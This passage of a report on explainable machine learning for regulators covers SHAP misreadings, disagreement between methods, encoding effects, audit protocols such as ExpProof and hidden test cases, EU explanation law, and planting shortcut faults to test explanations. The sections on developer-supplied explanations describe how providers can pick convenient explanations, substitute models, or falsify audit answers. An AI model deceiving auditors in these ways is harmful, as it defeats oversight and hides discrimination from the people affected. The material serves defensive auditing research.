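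The experiments only partly address the objection. SHAP did poorly even on tabular data, but the models tested were small neural networks, and many lenders use boosted trees. SHAP-based tools did much better in FinRegLab's evaluation, but on the different task of identifying which features accounted for a difference across a whole population. That is much closer to what SHAP measures than the effect of a small change for one person is.

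Knowledge about the model can also help an overseer interpret an attribution. If a regulator has required that a score never fall as income rises, the overseer already knows the direction of the effect, so a negative attribution to income suggests only that the applicant earns less than the baseline population.

### A zero for the protected feature

Inferring that a model treats groups alike because its SHAP value for gender or race is zero is a common misreading of explanations, according to *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024). A developer might offer such a value as evidence of equal treatment.

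Model B shows why it fails. The model doesn't use gender, so the usual form of SHAP gives gender an attribution of zero for every applicant. But résumé gaps stand in for gender among applicants without degrees, and women's scores average 0.64 while men's average 0.76. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.6, 85 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women get an interview.

Another form of SHAP does respond to such stand-ins. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the features in S, so revealing one feature also changes what we expect of the others. Most software simplifies this by treating the features as independent. Suppose the baseline is applicants without a degree, whose average score is 0.5, and one of them, a woman with a résumé gap, scores 0.2. The simplified form assigns −0.30 to the gap and nothing to gender. The original form assigns −0.24 to the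 gap and −0.06 to gender, because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.38.

Even the original form doesn't measure the difference between the groups. It gives −0.06 to every woman in this baseline and +0.06 to every man, a difference of 0.12, but the groups' average scores differ by 0.24. It attributes the other half to the résumé gap. The original form can also make the model appear to use gender when it doesn't.

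A non-zero attribution doesn't show that results are unequal, either. Suppose the developer adds 0.12 to the score of every woman without a degree and subtracts 0.12 from every man's. Both groups now average 0.5, but gender gets an attribution of 0.12 or −0.12 for everyone. To check whether the groups' average scores differ, an overseer should subtract one average from the other.

Comparing averages can miss differences in how a model treats each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both are approved, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Equal approval rates would hide this difference, and Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can't certify that a model is free of it. A regulator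 with access to the model could look for it by raising the debt of otherwise identical applicants from each group and comparing how far their scores fall.

Attributions can also mislead an overseer who wants to know whether a feature is a legitimate predictor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and several other methods give importance to features that have no statistical association with the outcome. This can happen when a model uses one feature to remove noise from another. Suppose repayment depends on basic salary, but the lender records only total pay and a housing allowance that is unrelated to salary. A good model subtracts the allowance from total pay to recover salary, so the allowance gets a sizeable attribution even though it does not predict repayment by itself.

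### When methods give different answers

An overseer who receives attributions from more than one method may find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models, and 21 of them had often seen methods give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan denial in which one method's attribution showed a bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another's showed it counting against the denial.

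Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But some pairs agreed closely. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided each picture into the same regions.

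In a separate online study, people who work with explanations were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many attribution methods compute different quantities, so we should expect them to conflict even when each is correct. For the graduate with a résumé gap, SHAP gives the gap −0.075, while a method that measures the effect of removing it gives zero, and both calculations are correct. The paper recommends checking first that the methods explain the same output with the same features, and then comparing how they treat absent features. If those match and the results still conflict, the conflict is more informative.

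Attributions can also change when a developer retrains a model, even if the model performs just as well as before. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained neural networks to classify heart recordings and varied only the random starting point. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attributions was just 0.52.

Correlated features are one likely cause. If two records of late payment contain nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must then put a different record first for each model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a general proof that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. An overseer judging one finished model needs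 faithfulness most, but she should expect the order of similar features to change at the next update unless she groups them, as FinRegLab's researchers did.

### How the developer encodes the features

Before training a model, developers routinely choose how to record each feature, such as whether to store age in years or in bands. Grouping values can change an attribution even if the model's formula stays the same. In the earlier rising model, the output equals the input. If developers replace the input values 1 and 2 with their midpoint, 1.5, the average output is still 1, but the attribution for a person at 2 falls from +1 to +0.5, and for a person at 1 it rises from 0 to +0.5.

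Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured such effects in census data on 46,144 people in Virginia, using boosted trees that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they grouped ages into bands and retrained the model, age moved up to 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Part of this reflects a real change in the model, because an age band gives it less information than an exact age. But in one example they kept the model fixed and grouped age into 12 bands, and age still fell from first to fifth in that person's ranking.

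Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a milder effect on rankings. He trained a random forest on older census data, froze it, and explained the same 120 predictions with age grouped into 3, 5 or 10 bands before it reached the model. Grouping age changed SHAP's attribution to age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP did. But the feature rankings hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979, and the three most important features typically stayed the same.

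Patel also shows that these changes are not errors in SHAP. Grouping the ages has exactly the same effect as explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, against a baseline of people whose ages have also shifted. With three equal bands, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29. Grouping changed the category of at most 5.8 per cent of predictions, so checking the model's decisions would have given little warning that the attributions had changed.

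The two studies used different data and models, and Patel reports typical changes while Hwang and colleagues emphasize large ones. Together they suggest that when the model stays fixed, a list of the top few features is fairly robust but the exact values are not, though individual cases can depart from this pattern. A rule such as "age may account for no more than 5 per cent of the total attribution" would be poor unless it also specified the encoding and the baseline.

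### Starting from the question

Bordt and colleagues offer a way to think about these difficulties. They define an explanation as a *statistic of a function*, a procedure that takes a model, a population and possibly one person's data, and returns a few numbers. Error rates and differences between groups also fit this definition. A statistic is useful only if it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question people have. The mean and the median both have interpretations, and statisticians know what each leaves out.

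In their view, feature attributions mostly lack such a link. The methods are all supposed to show which features are "important", but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof doesn't settle which one is right, because it assumes which properties importance should have. Completeness is a natural requirement for dividing up a total, but Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it is generally a poor fit for questions about what would happen if a feature changed.

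Bordt and colleagues conclude that an overseer should first state her question and then use the statistic that answers it. If one already exists for the property she cares about, she shouldn't try to infer that property from a general-purpose explanation. They apply this to readable models too, since inspecting a model's formula doesn't reveal whether it would disadvantage a group in use. For model B, the questions and statistics might be these:

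| Question | Statistic | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would removing the résumé gap help an applicant without a degree? | Score with and without the gap | Yes, from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Would it help a graduate? | Score with and without the gap | No, 0.9 either way |
| Does the model use gender? | Scores after changing only gender | No |
| Do men and women get different scores? | Difference in average scores | Yes, by 0.12 |
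| How do scores vary with education? | Projection onto the degree | Graduates average 0.4 more |
| How does a graduate with a gap end up 0.2 above average? | SHAP values | +0.275 for the degree, −0.075 for the gap |

The advice is hard to follow for an overseer who doesn't yet know what to ask. Someone overseeing a credit model with 500 variables can't test every combination of them, and a list of attributions at least gives her somewhere to start. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Bordt and colleagues also accept that explanations may help to find out why a classifier is unfair, once a proper measure has shown that it is. If an unexpected feature ranks high, the overseer can change it in a sample of applications and see how the scores change. A low rank is less useful because it doesn't justify skipping that test.

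## Explanations supplied by the developer

An overseer who computes feature attributions herself can choose the method, the baseline and the encoding of the features. Often the developer makes these choices instead, because only the developer has the model. The developer may also have a stake in what the explanation shows.

### Opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Raidl, von Luxburg and the legal scholar Michèle Finck argue that local explanations computed after a decision fail when the party giving them and the party receiving them have opposed interests. Their main example is a bank that refuses a loan and knows, when it writes the explanation, that the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. They don't object to explanations between parties that share a goal, such as a company that builds a tool for detecting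 skin cancer and the doctors who use it. Their argument is harsher than the later proposal by Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg to treat explanations as statistics.

The argument has five premises:

1. People ask for an explanation so that they can contest a decision or get a better one next time, and only a true explanation helps with either.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations fit the same decision.
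3. The developer chooses among them when it picks the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the model itself.
4. The developer expects the recipient to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one that nobody can contest.
5. The recipient has no correct explanation to compare it with, and so can't tell a good choice from a convenient one.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are trivial at best. At worst, they persuade people that a decision was objective when it wasn't.

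Experiments give good support to the claim that many explanations can fit one decision. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, each naming a change to the person's data that would have changed the decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. They also trained a classifier to 96 per cent accuracy on breast cancer data, then trained it again on random labels. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which version had been trained on the real labels.

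A developer can benefit from choosing which explanation to give, even if every explanation is true. The job applicant with a résumé gap and no degree scores 0.2 under hiring model B, and the employer interviews everyone above 0.6. She would have scored 0.9 with a degree or 0.8 without the gap, so either change would have got her an interview. An employer who doesn't want to discuss gaps can truthfully mention only the degree, and she won't learn that the gap, the feature that lowers women's scores, also lowered hers.

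A developer that is willing to go further can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look innocent, as researchers have repeatedly shown.

A bank has less incentive to mislead a regulator than a loan applicant, provided the regulator can detect misleading explanations. An applicant may deal with the bank only once, so the bank risks little by misleading her. A regulator supervises the same bank for years, so a bank caught giving a misleading explanation loses credibility with the regulator.

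The argument also doesn't apply when the overseer sets the summary's form. In the delegation game, she names the variables and demands particular coefficients, so the developer doesn't choose the explanation.

### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues also argue that anyone who can test an explanation no longer needs it. To find out whether explanations are related to the model at all, an examiner has to submit cases and compare the decisions with the explanations. If she can do that, she can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates on her own dataset. In their view, access to the source code and training data doesn't change this, because she still has no correct explanation to check against. They leave open which legal questions she could answer by submitting cases.

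Explanations could save an auditor time. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) work out how many queries an auditor needs with and without them. Their auditor wants to know whether a yes/no decision depends on one feature, such as the applicant's postcode. It does if two applicants who differ only in that feature can get different decisions. She knows the type of model but not the specific model. She submits cases one at a time, receives a decision and an explanation for each, and stops when she is ready to answer. If more than a share ε of all pairs differing only in that feature get different decisions, she must answer "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If no pair does, she must answer "no".

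Without explanations, she can test random pairs until she finds a pair that receives different decisions. If 1 pair in 100 would reveal the dependence, she needs to test about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The table shows what explanations add, where d is the number of features.

| Explanation | Model | Queries in the worst case | Result in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random pairs | Any | Proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ) | 9 to 905 on average for the trees below |
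| Nearest counterfactual | Linear | 1 | Not needed, since one query always suffices |
| Anchor | Linear | Proportional to d log(1/ε), as without explanations | Fewer than half as many as without anchors on census data |
| Decision path | Tree | Proportional to the number of nodes | 2 to 54 on average, for trees with 119 to 4,196 nodes |

The counterfactual result follows from simple geometry. Suppose a linear classifier approves an applicant when w·x + b is positive, where w contains the weights. The nearest point at which the decision changes is

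x′ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w.

In a linear model with weights w, the difference between an input x and its nearest counterfactual x′ is a multiple of w, so a feature changes exactly when its weight isn't zero. If the nearest counterfactual has the same postcode as the input, the model doesn't use postcodes. This inference is valid only if the developer must return the nearest counterfactual, under a distance agreed in advance. A developer that may choose among 100 counterfactuals can pick one with the same postcode even if the model uses postcodes.

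The same answer also reveals the entire classifier. The auditor can work out the weights, up to a common multiple, from the difference between x and x′, and then calculate b because x′ lies on the boundary. A lender that considers its model a trade secret therefore has a good reason to refuse. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest using cryptography to avoid it.

An anchor is a range of feature values around the applicant's own within which all, or nearly all, cases get the same decision. The developer can return a truthful anchor that gives the auditor no new information, for instance one that extends only away from the decision boundary, so anchors don't help in the worst case. In the experiments, the anchors were boxes of a fixed size around each case, and they helped a lot.

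For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. For the deepest tree trained on credit-default data, which had 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. On forest-cover data she needed 2 queries, but random testing needed only 9 for the deepest tree, so the explanations saved few queries.

Every tree in the experiments used the feature in question, so these averages show only how fast an auditor can find a dependence. Confirming that a tree doesn't use the feature takes far longer, because the auditor has to see all of its paths. A tree can also split on a feature without any decision depending on it, if both branches lead to the same result. An auditor who finds the feature in a path should therefore confirm the dependence with a pair of test cases.

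Explanations can therefore be useful even to someone who can submit cases, but the results assume that the developer answers truthfully. If the decisions are true but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify the explanations, which can take more queries than the explanations save. Suppose the share of cases inside an anchor that get the same decision is 5 percentage points lower than the developer claims. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, detecting this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 queries, whereas finding a dependence that shows up in 5 per cent of pairs takes only about 60 pairs. Yadav and colleagues accept that an auditor who expects lies should test the decisions without using anchors, which is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend. If the developer answers every query from a different model than the one it uses, no query will reveal the substitution.

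### Fixing, computing or proving the explanation

If an overseer fixes the explanation method in advance, including its settings, the comparison population and the feature encoding, the developer can't compute several explanations and send the most convenient one. This assumes that the overseer knows which question she wants to answer and that the developer follows the method correctly. The developer can still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations, and can learn from an early announcement what the overseer won't see.

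She could also compute the summary herself. She would then know that the calculation is right, but she would have to assume that the model she queries is the one used on customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a similar assumption failed. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public advertising library, run the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. A few altered answers can also distort a statistical test. In a test of 400 cases split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap of 1 percentage point in approval rates.

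**Proofs of explanations.** *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a bank explained the model it actually used. The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret and prevents the bank from replacing it later. For each applicant, the bank then sends a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the bank used the committed model and followed the agreed method, without revealing the model. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the application, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to the selection to prevent either from controlling it.

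Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. A version of LIME that first searches for the decision boundary took 4.85 minutes. But the neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features. Yadav and colleagues did not test anything as large as a credit model with 500 variables, which would presumably take much longer.

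The proof guarantees that every applicant faces the same model and that the bank computed the explanation correctly. It doesn't show that LIME answers the applicant's question or that the sealed model is fair. Yadav and colleagues also warn that it gives no protection if the bank built the model to deceive. Protecting against that would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. Their method therefore stops the bank from choosing an explanation after the fact, but many explanations still fit the same decision. An overseer might get more from a proof of a projection. This looks feasible in principle, since a projection, like LIME, is a regression on the model's outputs, but it would need many more cases than the 300 that LIME used here.

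**Hidden test cases.** Godinot and colleagues want to stop a developer from giving special answers to the cases an auditor is going to count. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The developer records its model's decision on every candidate and commits to the record.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and looks up those decisions by private information retrieval, an encrypted lookup that hides from the developer which entries she reads.

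The auditor includes a few cases whose real decisions she already knows, perhaps because she submitted them earlier through the developer's public service. If a recorded decision differs from the real one, she has caught the developer falsifying it. Since the developer doesn't know which candidates she will read, it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

Godinot and colleagues simulated a developer that wants to hide half of the gap between racial groups in the COMPAS data. The developer altered 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 20 known cases, the auditor's chance of catching the developer rose from 37 to 60 per cent. The protocol helps much less when one group is small. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of cases, the auditor's chance was only 2.8 per cent even with 50 known cases.

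These figures probably overstate the benefit. The theorem gives a number of altered answers that is sufficient, but not the minimum needed, for the developer to pass with a chosen probability. In the COMPAS case, that number is so far above the minimum that the simulated developer erases the entire gap. By a normal approximation, about 94 altered answers would give the developer the same 80 per cent chance of passing. The auditor would then catch the developer about 42 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on 37 per cent.

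The protocol guarantees that the developer can't tailor its answers to the sample. It assumes that the candidates resemble the people the model will judge and that the auditor independently knows some of the decisions. Much of the protocol's ability to catch a developer comes from that knowledge, since an ordinary audit with 50 known cases would already catch the COMPAS developer 68 per cent of the time.

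### Explanations that people can safely act on

Recipients also use explanations to decide what to change, and a misleading one can cost them money. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study how a developer can avoid this without disclosing its model. In their example, a car insurer gives a driver a quote and an explanation, and she decides whether to change something about her car or her driving before reapplying.

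Suppose a driver gets an insurance quote of €1,000, explained with a simplified formula in which a tracking device would save her €200. The device costs €150, so she buys it. If the real model lowers her premium by only €80, she has lost €70.

Write g for the insurer's model, f for the simplified formula and x₀ for the driver's current features. Vo and colleagues prove that the formula can be safe for drivers with any possible costs only if

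f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change x that would really lower the premium. In other words, the formula must never exaggerate a saving. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this.

The insurer can avoid the problem by recommending a specific change and stating the premium that would follow. In the example, it would tell the driver that the device lowers her premium to €920. She would compare the €80 saving with the €150 cost and decline. Since she accepts only if the saving covers the cost, no recommendation can leave her worse off than doing nothing. The insurer can still get her to make any change that wouldn't hurt her by recommending it.

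The guarantee assumes that the insurer honours the stated premium, that the driver knows her own costs, and that she either follows the recommendation or changes nothing. It doesn't ensure that the recommendation is the best one for her, since the insurer could recommend a change that saves her €10 when another would save her €100.

The developer's promise largely answers the objection from Bordt and colleagues for people who want a better result next time, because they can make the change, reapply and hold the developer to it. It does little for people who want to contest a decision. If the rejected job applicant is told that a degree would get her an interview, she could safely act on that, as long as she weighed the cost, and still never learn how the model treats résumé gaps.

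### When to check the model

An overseer can obtain a summary only once a model exists. Before training, she can ban certain inputs or limit the model's form. After deployment, she can judge results, such as defaults or differences in approval rates. Gillis and colleagues argue for oversight at the stage in between, after the developer has trained the model but before using it. They also distinguish the stage a rule covers from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance. For example, a regulator can set a rule about the trained model and investigate only if something goes wrong.

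They compare the options using their example of three lending rules: risky, conservative and imprecise. In a quarter of cases, the training data show that a downturn is certain. Otherwise, the chance of good times is two-thirds. The regulator wants the conservative rule if a downturn is certain and the risky rule if not, while the lender always prefers the risky rule. Inspecting a model costs the regulator c. The last row of the table is calculated from their payoffs.

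| Policy | Regulator's expected utility | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Severe penalty after a bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspect the model before deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspect the model only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |
| Mild penalty after a bad outcome | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The severe penalty fails because the lender can't control the economy. Even when good times are likely, the lender chooses the conservative rule to avoid being punished for bad luck. Banning the lender from using information about a coming downturn doesn't help either, because it would choose the risky rule anyway.

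The mild penalty, which takes away only the lender's profit, serves the regulator as well as a free inspection would. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty can work in this example but point out that it may fail if good times remain possible after a bad signal. With their payoffs, the lender would choose the risky rule if the chance of good times after a bad signal exceeded one third. The case for inspecting models before deployment is therefore strongest when results depend heavily on luck, when the law limits penalties, or when the harm is hard to undo. If the training data closely resemble the conditions in which the lender will use the model, checking results may be enough.

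Waiting for a bad outcome cuts the expected cost of inspection by three quarters in this example, but by then some borrowers have already been harmed. The regulator also needs the model as it was when the lender made the decisions. A lender that retrains its model every month could hand over a later version, by mistake or on purpose. A dated commitment of the kind ExpProof uses would let her verify that she has the right version, even if she never asked for proof of any individual explanation.

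### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to explanations, but it mostly expects them from a party with an interest in the decision. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading case, C-203/22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of a negative credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and did not clearly explain how it had produced the original one.

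The Court based its ruling on Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It held that the company must explain, concisely and in terms the person concerned can understand, the procedure and principles it applied to her data to reach the result. Trade secrecy is not an absolute defence. Bauer and colleagues infer that the duty could extend even to a model's parameters if these helped the person to understand and contest the result. Such an extension is more plausible for a short scorecard than for a long series of decision trees.

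The ruling partly settles a question that was still open in 2022, when Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and expected the Court to make the final decision. Bauer and colleagues think the Court meant an explanation of what the person could change to get a different score. The kind of recommendation Vo and colleagues propose would fit that reading, but it would suit the woman in this case poorly, because she had reason to think the score was wrong and needed to know what had produced it.

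When lenders assess someone's creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives that person the right to request human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

Three articles of the AI Act deal with understanding high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and for scoring people's credit:

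- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight, through measures that the developer builds into the system or specifies for its users to carry out.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

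The European Union has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties, including Articles 13 and 14, now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and its original date was 2 August 2026. Even if that date still stands, the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

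A right to an explanation doesn't give an applicant a way to check it. She sees one decision and one explanation, but even a basic consistency test requires many of both. Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary between consumers and scoring companies that would produce the explanations itself. It could apply one method to every company and compare explanations across many applicants. It would still need access to the models and some assurance that the companies use those models.

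## Testing explanations on models with known faults

FinRegLab's researchers had no list of the true causes of a credit model's behaviour, so they couldn't check whether a tool had found them. Other researchers deliberately put a fault into a model, so they know in advance what a good explanation should reveal. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a set of tests for models that answer questions about pictures, illustrates why this knowledge matters. If an explanation highlights the words "left of" in a question, the model may have used those words or taken a shortcut that the explanation hides. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the model reached its answer.

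A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Accuracy figures often fail to reveal shortcuts. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on the shortcut still scores well.

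### Faithful, understandable and useful

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, *understandable* if the overseer can follow it and reason from it, and *useful* if it helps her make a better decision. Guo and colleagues complain that researchers usually test for properties such as faithfulness without asking whether the explanation improves any decision.

An explanation can be faithful, understandable or useful without being all three. A complete list of the decision trees behind a credit score is faithful, but nobody can follow it. A bank's statement that it "assesses your ability to repay" is easy to understand, but it is false if the model relies mainly on postcodes. The summary of the hiring models by degree is faithful and understandable, but it is useless to an employer who worries about résumé gaps, because it is the same for models A and B.

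An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews and found that highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for words chosen by LIME.

Understandability also depends on the reader. Popoola and Sheppard point out that two groups can receive equally good attributions but differ in how well they can understand and act on them, and that no existing metric measures this difference.

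Comparing an explanation with a fault planted in the model tests whether the explanation is faithful. An algorithm can test whether it contains the information a decision requires. Only an experiment with people can show whether they understand the explanation and make better decisions with it.

### Planting a fault in a classifier

The method goes back to Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, and much the same group refined it two years later. In its later form it has five steps:

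1. Alter the training data so that an irrelevant signal predicts one answer. For example, paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who hasn't reached puberty.
2. Train one model on the altered data and a clean twin on the original data.
3. Check that the faulty model learned the fault. Take X-rays without the tag that the model places in other age groups, add the tag, and count how many move to the pre-puberty group. The researchers called a model faulty if more than 85 per cent moved, and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did for any of the signals they planted.
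4. Produce explanations of both models, for images with the tag and for the same images without it.
5. Count a detection when the explanation of the faulty model points to the tag, and a false alarm when the explanation of the clean twin does.

The third step matters because a model may not learn the planted fault. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, but the models adopted only four as shortcuts, so an explanation that didn't mention the fifth would have been correct.

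The 2020 tests used a neural network trained to tell birds from dogs. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network matched 97 per cent of backgrounds to the right animal even with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

Researchers tested 15 attribution methods, which mark the important parts of a picture as a heat map, and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures score close to 0, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient ideal, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and one of the two lowest scorers from the first comparison had the highest score, 0.98. But the lenient ideal was each method's own attribution for the background alone, so the comparison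 partly measured whether a method agreed with itself. The conclusion that attributions can reveal a model's reliance on the background seems fair for the 13 methods that scored at least 0.44 against the first ideal.

Attributions did worse on other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
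- **Erased learning.** They reset the upper layers of a trained network to random values. Several methods, including Guided Backprop, which traces an output back to individual pixels, produced almost the same maps as before.
- **Unfamiliar pictures.** They gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothes, although the two networks ranked the pixels in mostly unrelated orders. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the problem.

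A method that reveals one kind of fault may therefore not help with another. Even a faithful explanation may be of limited use. In the test on backgrounds, the maps correctly showed that the network relied on the background, but many of the 54 people who saw such maps in a related study did not firmly reject the faulty model.

### Faults the overseer does and doesn't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the overseer, unlike the researchers in the bird test, doesn't know where to look. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested three types of explanation: feature attributions, concept tests and rankings of the training images that had most influenced an output.

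The table gives their results for feature attributions when the image contains the tag. Each number is the similarity between the method's heat map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A good method should score high for the faulty model and low for the clean one.

| Method | Hand, faulty | Hand, clean | Knee, faulty | Knee, clean | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
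| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop's maps mark the tag even when the model does not use it, which fits the earlier finding that they barely change when researchers erase part of what a network has learned. Anyone who checked only the faulty models would miss this and rate the method best. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the clean model than for the faulty one, so an overseer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which model she had.

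An overseer who doesn't suspect the tag has no particular reason to examine images that contain it, so the researchers also compared the two models' heat maps for images without the tag. If those maps look alike, they won't alert her to the tag. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. They still conclude that attributions don't reveal an unsuspected tag.

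The conclusion is probably right, but these numbers are poor evidence for it because the comparison lacks a baseline of two clean models. Two networks that differ only in their random starting point can have quite different attributions, as the study of heart recordings found, so a difference between two maps doesn't show that either model is faulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, also compares explanations of faulty and clean models and argues that some methods may detect unsuspected faults. An overseer usually has only one model, with no clean version to compare it with.

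More fundamentally, a heat map can mark only what is in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a small patch in the training pictures for a task that involved recognising sheep. The heat map for a misclassified test picture could not show the patch, because that picture didn't contain it, so the researchers had to examine the training data to find the cause.

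The other types of explanation also depended on the user already suspecting the fault. A concept test called TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it struggled with the blur. It raised no false alarms on clean models. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, the faulty model looked like the clean one. Rankings of training images revealed a fault only if the researchers started from an image that contained the signal. In a study of 200 people, only those who were warned about possible faults and also saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

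These explanations are therefore better at checking a suspicion than at finding a fault nobody has thought of. An overseer should list her suspicions first, create test cases that contain each suspected signal, and compare the results with those for a model she knows to be clean.

### Simulated users

An explanation can be faithful and still lack the information that a particular decision requires. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, test for this before they recruit any people. They train an algorithm to do the overseer's task using only what she would see:

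1. Generate many examples of the task, each with the information a person would receive and the correct answer. If the task is to detect a fault, this means training many models with the fault and many without.
2. Train the algorithm to predict the answer from the information.
3. Measure its accuracy on new examples, and repeat the process for every type of explanation under consideration.

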